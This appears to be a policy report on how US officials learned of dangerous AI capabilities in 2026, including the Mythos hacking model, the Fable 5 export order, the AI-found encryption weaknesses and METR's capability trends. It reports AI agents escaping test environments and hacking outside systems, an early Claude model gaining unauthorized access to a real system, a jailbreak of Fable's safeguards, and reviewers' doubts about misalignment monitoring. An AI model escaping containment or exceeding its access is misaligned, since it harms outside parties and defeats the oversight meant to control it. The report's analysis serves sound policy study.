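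| Executive Order 14409 | Covered frontier models, for review | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No | Cyber; the framework reportedly refers to "national security risks" |
| Memorandum 11 | Companies' security, and possibly joint tests | At any time | No | Mainly theft and sabotage by adversaries |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incidents | Afterward | No federal law requires it | Not publicly defined |
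| State laws | Safety frameworks, incidents and, in California, risks of internal deployment | Incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York); internal risks about every three months | Yes | Catastrophic risks, including biological, cyber and loss of control |
| UK AISI | Results of its own tests | Usually before release, if developers agree | No | Cyber and others |

The clearest gap is in biology. A model that was highly capable in virology but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold in Executive Order 14409. CAISI could test it for biological risk, but no rule specifies which results should concern the government or who must act on them. Biology could end up as no agency's responsibility, as it did among In-Q-Tel's partners.

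The longest gap in the government's view comes while a company is using a model internally. The federal review starts when the company is preparing a release, by which point its staff may have been using the model for months. A model that the company never releases may not be reviewed at all. The framework reportedly limits employees' access during the review, but that helps for 30 days at most. Under the 2023 rule, officials would have known that such a model was coming. The nearest equivalent today is a summary submitted to an emergency office in California.

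Open models are missing too, including those from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are close behind the American frontier. CAISI tests some of them, but it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, only after Z.ai had released the weights, and downloaded copies of a model can't be recalled.

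## How did the government learn of the dangerous capabilities that appeared in 2026?

In 2026, officials learned of dangerous capabilities mostly from companies. In the spring, Anthropic briefed them on a model that was unusually good at hacking. In June, Amazon reportedly warned them of a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed that some of their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told officials about their progress toward breaking encryption. The government used these four warnings in very different ways.

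### Claude Mythos Preview

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes the model's hacking ability to its training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. In about a month of tests, the model found what Anthropic called "thousands" of serious flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other software. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, let an attacker crash machines remotely and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The total is less certain, because Anthropic had not yet reported how many of the flaws it had validated.

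The tests suggest that the capability existed inside Anthropic by about mid-March at the latest. If an official had asked the company a few months earlier what it was training the model to do, the answer probably would not have mentioned hacking. Finding the capability required testing the model, and Anthropic was the first to do that.

The public learned of Anthropic's Mythos model through a data leak on March 26, according to Claw Times, a small news site summarizing better sources. On March 29, the site adds, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely" in 2026. Anthropic later confirmed that it had told the Trump administration about the model. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes co-founder Jack Clark as saying that "the government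 has to know about this stuff".

Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 12 days after the leak. That day a company official said it had been briefing CISA, the Commerce Department and others, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The official would not say whether the Pentagon was among them. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) adds CAISI to the list. If the March report of private warnings was right, some officials knew at least nine days before the announcement and probably within a few weeks of Anthropic discovering the capabilities.

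Anthropic took the main protective step itself. It kept Mythos from the public and, through a program called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected companies, including Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic told MeriTalk and other outlets that it did not intend to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped eventually to sell models of the same class with better safeguards.

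Intelligence agencies wanted secure code but also wanted to use AI to find weaknesses in networks, a person familiar with their thinking told Defense One. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expected the government to have to choose, because using a flaw to break into an adversary's network might leave American systems with the same flaw exposed. An agency that hears about a new hacking ability may therefore want to use it as well as warn people about it.

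The government's response, led by national cyber director Sean Cairncross, was uneven. The administration reportedly held calls with the heads of technology and security companies, but Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) describes the subject as a "hot potato" for officials because of the dispute with Anthropic over its Pentagon contract. On April 21, two weeks after the announcement, Axios reported that CISA still had no access to the model, though some other agencies were using it. CISA helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend themselves. Its officials had been warned but couldn't try the model to see what those services would face.

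On June 2, eight weeks after the announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber skills. Until then, officials' lead time depended mainly on how long Anthropic and its competitors chose to hold such models back. Adamski had noted that when one such model appears, others usually follow soon. Anthropic released one to the public after 63 days.

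### Claude Fable 5 and the June order

Anthropic released that model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, relying on safeguards to stop customers from using its hacking skills. According to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get past those safeguards before the release. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but the company said at the launch that someone probably would eventually.

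At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more powerful model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the company couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that night. A US official confirmed the next day that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

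The order reportedly came after Amazon contacted the administration. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, writes that Amazon provided details of a jailbreak and that the White House became worried about China's access to the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it had little to gain from a shutdown. That makes it more likely that Amazon's concern was serious, though the company may still have misjudged the problem.

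The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the flaw was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts:

| | The government's account, as David Sacks gave it | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the flaw | A "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides | A tester whose report the government had received |
| How serious it was | It made a cyber weapon usable | It was narrow, and exposed a few minor software flaws that people already knew about |
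| Whether other models could do the same | Not addressed | Yes, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without any jailbreak |
| What happened before the order | Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused | The government gave only verbal evidence, and the letter contained no details |

Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, did not sign the letter. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in calling the flaw minor. The government has never published the order, so outsiders can't compare either account with what Commerce knew. The strongest evidence for Anthropic's account is that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. If the danger came from what Fable could do, officials should have been equally worried about a competitor's model with the same capabilities.

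Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Amodei, had made much the same argument a few days before the letter arrived. Defense Secretary Hegseth saw the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

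Commerce had an awkward legal tool for acting on the warning. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on its power to tell a company privately that a product now needs an export license, the same power it had used to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the order unprecedented and notes that the power normally concerns weapons of mass destruction.

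An export control can stop foreigners from getting a product, but it can't directly require the maker to repair it. A blanket ban on foreign employees might have denied model access to some of the engineers who could repair the safeguards. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to such remote access.

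The government eased the restrictions with an exemption on June 26, 14 days after the order. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable on its own platforms on July 1, so the public went without the model for 19 days. The quick return doesn't show who was right, since Anthropic could have fixed a dangerous flaw in that time or officials could have decided the flaw was never very dangerous.

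This warning led to the fastest and strongest action of the four, but officials received it only after the model's release, when customers could already use it.

### Agents that left their test environments

Developers test AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, on computers that are supposed to be isolated from outside systems. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had escaped such environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Unlike the hacking skill that Anthropic described in April, these incidents had already caused some harm to people outside the companies who had not agreed to take part in a test.

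European officials knew of the capabilities by mid-October, because by then the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported that month in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. It is less clear when American officials learned, and whether the companies told them privately before telling the public.

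California's law may have required a report within 15 days, if the incidents met its definition of a critical safety incident. The federal Super Intelligence Force began asking for incident reports in the fall. The review under Executive Order 14409 might not have caught the incidents, because an agent can escape during a test long before its developer plans a release. Europe has a similar difficulty, since some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI law covers this kind of testing.

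British testers had seen something similar in July, when models from the same two companies took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anyone in Washington who read about those tests had reason to ask American developers about their own test environments.

### The weaknesses in encryption

Officials received the fourth warning months before the public heard about it. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. These private conversations had been going on since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

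The exact dates are secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said only that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had reported them promptly. The summer conversations may have begun with general progress and turned to particular weaknesses later. The public timeline is therefore incomplete:

| Date | What happened |
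|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | The companies and the government begin private talks |
| October 1 | The NSA announces new measures to protect sensitive government systems against quantum computers |
| October | Anthropic pauses its AI work on breaking cryptography |
| November | Google's work of this kind comes almost to a standstill |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes a different, theoretical attack on two of the newer standards |
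| December 2 | The NSA calls for an immediate speed-up in the switch to newer encryption |
| December 3 | Britain's cybersecurity agency confirms that the discovery is new and valid |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI say that they found the weaknesses |

If the talks began on the last day of summer, they started 71 days before the government warned the public, and they probably started earlier. In an October announcement on its *News & Highlights* page, the NSA attributed the new measures to the threat from quantum computers and to an executive order on cryptographic attacks. Some of the officials involved may already have known what the AI companies had found, but nobody has said so.

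The NSA was the right agency to tell, for the same reasons its earlier warning about quantum computers worked. The agency asked the AI companies to pause their research, partly because, VandeHei reports, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to move their systems to the newer algorithms by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

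Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and expected only governments, not criminals, to be able to exploit the weaknesses. The warning therefore seems to have arrived in time to act on it.

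Officials informed the public less well. On November 30 Anthropic published its attack on two standards meant to survive quantum computers, and independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Two days later the NSA said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting systems now in use. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it meant Anthropic's research. Whitehouse said the next day that the private discoveries and Anthropic's attack were "not in the same ballpark".

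The NSA and two other agencies said on December 2 that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was. Bitcoin fell sharply. On December 5, the companies and the administration coordinated their statements to calm people. Officials had good reason to withhold the details, since attackers could use them, but they could have distinguished the two discoveries from the start without helping attackers.

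### A request to pause, and perhaps a rule

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, reports that the NSA has shared draft rules with AI companies. Some employees would need security clearances to do sensitive work on cryptography, customers would find it harder to use AI models to look for weaknesses, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether the government intends the rules to be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

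The proposal resembles the NSA's attempt in the 1970s to restrict academic research on cryptography, which ended in a voluntary review of papers. The government has a stronger case this time. Many mathematicians could work on public-key cryptography in 1977, but only a few companies now have the computing power for the strongest models, and some are willing to cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how people do such work and who sees the results.

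The opposing argument is that American rules don't bind anyone abroad. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate is right, a two-month pause uses up about two-thirds of the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI, which want to resume their research, also argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time.

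The rules could also affect future warnings. A company that must show the NSA its findings would be less free to withhold them, which would help officials. But American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and one of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to see it. Researchers who expect that could switch topics or work elsewhere.

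### Who gave the warnings

| Episode | Who warned officials | When officials heard | When the public heard | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Reportedly by March 29 | Leak on March 26, announcement on April 7 | Talked to companies; some agencies started using the model |
| Fable 5 | Reportedly Amazon | By June 12 | June 12 | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, which led it to shut the model down |
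| Escaped agents | Anthropic and OpenAI | By mid-October in Europe; unclear in Washington | When the companies disclosed it | European regulators questioned both companies |
| Encryption | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | From the summer | December 2, with the companies named on December 5 | Asked for a pause, told Britain and urged a faster switch |

None of these accounts credits In-Q-Tel, DIU, DARPA or a technology-watch office with a warning. The NSA and CAISI came closest to discovering a danger themselves, because they test models, but according to the published accounts they learned of the dangers from the companies. One of the warnings did come from an investor, Amazon.

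The public accounts may be misleading. In-Q-Tel's reports and the work of intelligence analysts are mostly secret, and an agency that had learned about Mythos from a source inside Anthropic would have had good reason not to say so. The companies also want to be seen as responsible, so reporters hear more about their briefings than about anyone else's. On the other hand, Defense One reports that NSA analysts were casually chatting about Mythos around the time of its announcement, which is slight evidence that those analysts had not spent months preparing.

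There may have been more than four episodes. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or held back several of them, but doesn't name the models or say what was wrong with them. If the report is right, warnings may have led officials to stop some dangerous models before the public heard of them, but officials could also have blocked harmless models without having to explain why.

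In the known cases, how officials used a warning depended heavily on the powers they already had. The NSA could tell the owners of sensitive networks to replace their encryption, and it had a replacement ready. Commerce could restrict exports, so it treated a safeguards problem as a problem of foreign access. CISA could advise hospitals and banks about Mythos but couldn't make Anthropic give it the model. None of them could have required Anthropic to report what its tests had found in March.

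## Could investing, buying or funding research give early warning of a dangerous AI capability?

Investing, buying or funding research would probably not give early warning of a dangerous capability at a leading AI company, where such capabilities are likely to appear first. A frontier developer has little reason to let a government investor in, its models improve faster than the Pentagon can buy them, and its staff use a new model before there is a product to sell. In-Q-Tel, DIU and DARPA have a better chance of noticing when the same capability reaches smaller or foreign companies, which can happen within months.

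### What would a frontier company give in return?

In-Q-Tel has usually invested between $500,000 and $3 million in a company, and the prototype agreements DIU signed up to 2023 averaged about $3.8 million. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). That is about $7.4 million an hour, roughly twice DIU's average agreement and more than twice the top of In-Q-Tel's usual range.

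Unlike In-Q-Tel's start-ups, Anthropic doesn't need the CIA as a customer, and it can now raise money from the public. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, mentions Anthropic's recent "blockbuster" stock market listing. In-Q-Tel could buy shares, but a few million dollars' worth would not get it into board meetings.

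The listing did produce a warning of sorts. In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). That threshold is twice the fastest pace of progress the company had sustained before AI was contributing much to the research. Officials and competitors could both read the statement for free.

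The government can still offer things that private investors can't, such as security clearances, intelligence about foreign hackers and the NSA's skill at testing. A company may well share more information in return. But these benefits come from the NSA and other security agencies, so an investment fund or a purchasing office adds little to the exchange.

In-Q-Tel's best chance of placing an observer on the board of a frontier AI developer would be to invest while the company is still small. It would have to guess correctly which small company would become a frontier developer, and a company that later raised billions from others might not let an investor with a very small stake keep its observer.

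### How much changes while officials wait?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for the tasks that the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, their horizons reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

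If that pace continues, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(D/3.6) during a delay of D months. A three-month delay is 3/3.6, or 0.83, of a doubling, so the horizon grows by a factor of 2^0.83, or about 1.8.

| Delay | Where it comes from | Growth in the horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Longest federal review under Executive Order 14409 | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3 months | DIU's deadline for making an award | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
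| 172 days | DIU's actual average | 3 times | 80 hours |
| 1 year | DIU's shortest planned prototype | 10 times | 270 hours, or about 7 working weeks |
| 2 years | DIU's longest planned prototype | 100 times | 2,700 hours, or more than a working year |

When one delay follows another, the growth factors multiply. By the time a company has waited 172 days for an award and spent a year on a prototype, the newest models will have a horizon about 30 times as long as when the company applied. DIU's staff would learn from the company's proposal much sooner, but only about what the company already had to sell.

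DARPA forecast the rise of deep learning well when it bet early on the field, but no one could have used that forecast to predict which model would learn to break into computers, or when.

### Longer tasks are not the same as more danger

A model's time horizon measures the length of the tasks it can complete, not how much harm they could do. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to build a particular kind of cyberattack. A model with a 27-hour horizon would pass 40 hours while a company waited three months for a DIU award, even though its horizon had not yet doubled. Growth from 400 hours to 4,000 might add almost nothing to the danger of that attack. The arithmetic can be used to estimate how out of date an official's knowledge may become, but not to predict which month's growth will matter.

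The measure also favors work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Models still do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

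This may mean that biological dangers grow more slowly than the table suggests, because it can take weeks in a laboratory to learn whether a biological design works. Hacking is much closer to what METR measures. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, twice as fast as before. At that rate they would grow eightfold in a year, close to the table's tenfold.

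Real work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. This gap is a strong objection to using the chart to predict when AI will do a researcher's job. It matters less for hacking, where an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once.

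Small errors in the doubling time become large errors in a two-year forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a 10% change turns the two-year factor of 100 into anything from 67 to 170. The time horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

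The same proportional increase in task length may also be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody yet knows whether there is another easy stretch, or a hard one, beyond 27 hours.

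Even METR's staff have had trouble forecasting a year ahead. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works there, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours makes the forecast look about right, although METR has changed the tasks since.

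### Before there is a product

A new capability first appears while a model is still training on the company's own computers. Engineers test the model, then other employees start using it, and selected partners may get it before the public does. Neither DIU nor In-Q-Tel is likely to see these stages at a frontier developer.

Mythos had its hacking skills by about mid-March 2026, and a model of the same class went on sale on June 9, so a buyer who waited for the product would have lost about 12 weeks of warning. An inspector who tested Mythos too early could also have found nothing special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, from the far better version that partners received in April.

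Investing in a company gives no early warning of problems the company itself hasn't noticed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to someone else's real system during a hacking test in January 2026. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. In July it searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three such incidents, but the search missed the January one. Anthropic found that incident in August and published it on September 9, so a government observer on its board could not have reported it in the spring.

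Some dangerous capabilities may matter most inside the company that develops them. If a model speeds up AI research, it leaves less time to prepare for every other danger, even if the company never sells it. METR investigated this at Anthropic with unusually good access. According to Cotra, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Anthropic's staff said informally that internal models made them about 12 times as productive.

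METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that its public version omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic redacted because it could help other developers. That is a sensible commercial reason, and it suggests that the company would also be careful about showing the same evidence to a minor investor.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR reached a more worrying conclusion about models that existed on July 15. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15, which is about how long horizons take to double at the current pace.

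### How sure can direct testers be?

An agency with early access to a model would still have to understand the model's abilities, and the best testers aren't sure that they do. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model had. METR judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

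Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and cost more than $1 million. That alone would take about a fifteenth of CAISI's annual budget. By METR's trend, models would complete half of those tasks within about a month of reaching a 27-hour horizon.

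In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of their training or safeguards. The reviewers called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

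The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. But that report included examples the company had left out of the public version, which made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. An official who read only the public version would probably have been too reassured.

Anthropic has had trouble measuring its own models, too. Its best tests of AI research skill are now too easy to tell strong models apart, according to a security writer's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its automated safeguards, and raised its estimate of some chemical and biological risks when it did.

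Epoch AI's study of Mythos shows how much remains uncertain even after a model is in use. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. An analyst extending the trend would have expected that skill in about November 2026, but Anthropic had it by the spring. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

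Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Epoch AI could not tell from the public evidence whether the model was also a big advance in finding flaws. Twenty-one organizations, some of them using Mythos, recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average. But they were also spending much more on the search, partly with credits Anthropic offered, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw.

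### What scouts could see that testers miss

Buying AI systems can make officials take a warning about them seriously. In *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a group at OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders and other experts. One said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Several thought decision-makers needed more direct experience with the technology. An officer who has watched a model do a week's work in an hour is more likely to believe a tester who says the next one could be dangerous.

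Government testers concentrate on a few large models, but a small company can get much more out of a model by connecting it to the right tools, as the teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge did. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. If that is right, an agency that watches only frontier models will underestimate what skilled users can do with cheaper ones. In-Q-Tel and DIU regularly meet companies like AISLE.

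Some start-ups test frontier models before the public can use them. XBOW, a cybersecurity company, had access to Mythos Preview and compared it with five other frontier models on its own tests. Irregular, also a small firm, designed a hacking test that Epoch AI could use to compare models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A firm like this might welcome the CIA as a customer, so In-Q-Tel could realistically get a board seat at one. The firm would probably have promised to keep the AI developers' secrets, but its directors would still learn whether sales were growing fast and whether its tests had become too easy for the models.

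Federal review of frontier models may never reach biology and robotics start-ups. But In-Q-Tel's biology practice might meet a company with a small, specialized model for designing proteins, and a DARPA manager might fund its founders' research before they start the company.

AI could also help someone invent a dangerous technology other than an AI model. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at today's pace, and the last of the Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. The warning would probably come from a company that makes sensors, like the imaginary start-up whose founders pitched to a government fund. CAISI's testers would have no reason to talk to that company, but In-Q-Tel, DIU and DARPA would.

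People who move between AI companies and government are another source of warning, because they can tell surprising results from advertising. But their knowledge goes out of date as quickly as a model does. An official who left a frontier company a year ago last saw its work when models' time horizons were about a tenth as long. They are probably most useful for judging a warning that comes from another source.

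The strongest case for scouting concerns open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first day a commercially available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

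The gap between open and closed models depends on what people measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can handle. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap for hacking, based on GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. These figures compare open models with closed ones that are already public, and companies may have had the same abilities in private for months before release.

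This gap gives an agency lead time. If a closed model goes on sale with a dangerous new skill, officials have about three to seven months before a similar model may be available to download, and anyone who downloads it can try to remove its safeguards. CAISI and its British counterpart test some of these downloadable models, and in July they published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). But they can't test every modified version, and nobody has a full list of them.

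The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. In-Q-Tel and DIU staff could ask every company they review what model its product runs on and how the company has changed it. The answers would not be representative, because companies that want to work with the Pentagon may avoid Chinese models or be reluctant to admit using them. Officials would still learn which models are spreading and what people are adapting them to do, and asking would not require a new law.

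## What would a channel that gives early warning need?

To give early warning of a dangerous AI capability, a channel would have to show officials what a company's newest models can do before outsiders can use them. It would also need a recipient that companies are willing to tell, and an agency already responsible for acting on what they report. Researchers have proposed ways to build such a channel since at least 2021, and the government has tried several of their ideas, usually in a weaker form.

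### Measuring AI all the time

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments should measure AI as routinely as they measure inflation. Officials would run standard tests on systems that companies already sell, follow scores on public benchmarks, count research papers by topic and track who uses very large amounts of computing. Computing use could give the earliest signal, because language models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing.

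Whittlestone and Clark gave no budget and suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as a competition to find flaws in common computer vision systems. They ruled out asking companies for anything an ordinary customer couldn't get, but left room for companies to share confidential information about security threats. Officials limited to products on sale could not have tested hacking skills like those of Mythos before other customers could.

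Routine measurement works better for open models, because officials who test a closed model on the day it goes on sale have some months to prepare for a downloadable one with similar capabilities. The results still have to reach decision-makers. Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government might fund a "measurement body" with no connection to the right officials. CAISI came close to being such a body in June, when its tests apparently had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models.

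The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI policies, wants the government to look further ahead. Its March 2026 paper, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood), argues that a small office tracking the growth of AI computing could have predicted the industry's electricity shortage years in advance. It recommends giving this work to CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, and having Congress write both offices into law so that a new administration could not easily redirect them.

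The electricity example is convincing because demand followed a smooth trend, but dangerous skills can improve suddenly, as Mythos's skill at exploiting software flaws did. Hiring would also be hard, since federal pay is capped at around $250,000 and the median software engineer in the AI industry earns more than $500,000.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately, so that the maker can fix it before attackers find out. O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted this practice to AI after interviewing 66 experts. Their process has four steps:

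1. A finder discovers that a model has a dangerous capability. The finder may be the developer, a testing firm, a government tester or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably a government office that takes reports from everyone. The report gives the test results and the developer's precautions. It leaves out the model's design, training data and training methods, which spies or competitors might want.
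3. The coordinator judges how urgent the report is and sends it to a working group for that kind of danger. A lead agency runs each group, such as CISA for hacking or the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons.
4. The lead agency checks the finding, and defenders prepare. These include other agencies, AI companies and, for biology, the firms that make DNA to order. The president and the National Security Council hear about the gravest threats.

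The coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, according to O'Brien and colleagues. That sum is about half of CAISI's budget, or a little more than an hour of Anthropic's revenue in August 2026. It does not cover testing or the defenders' work.

The paper imagines a case that now looks prescient. A company discovers, partway through training, that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the danger, and agencies work with the company to find and fix the flaws. A year later an adversary builds a similar model but can do little damage with it.

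The Mythos episode began in much the same way, but CISA couldn't confirm the danger for itself because it didn't have the model. Defenders also got about two months, not a year, before a model of the same class went on sale.

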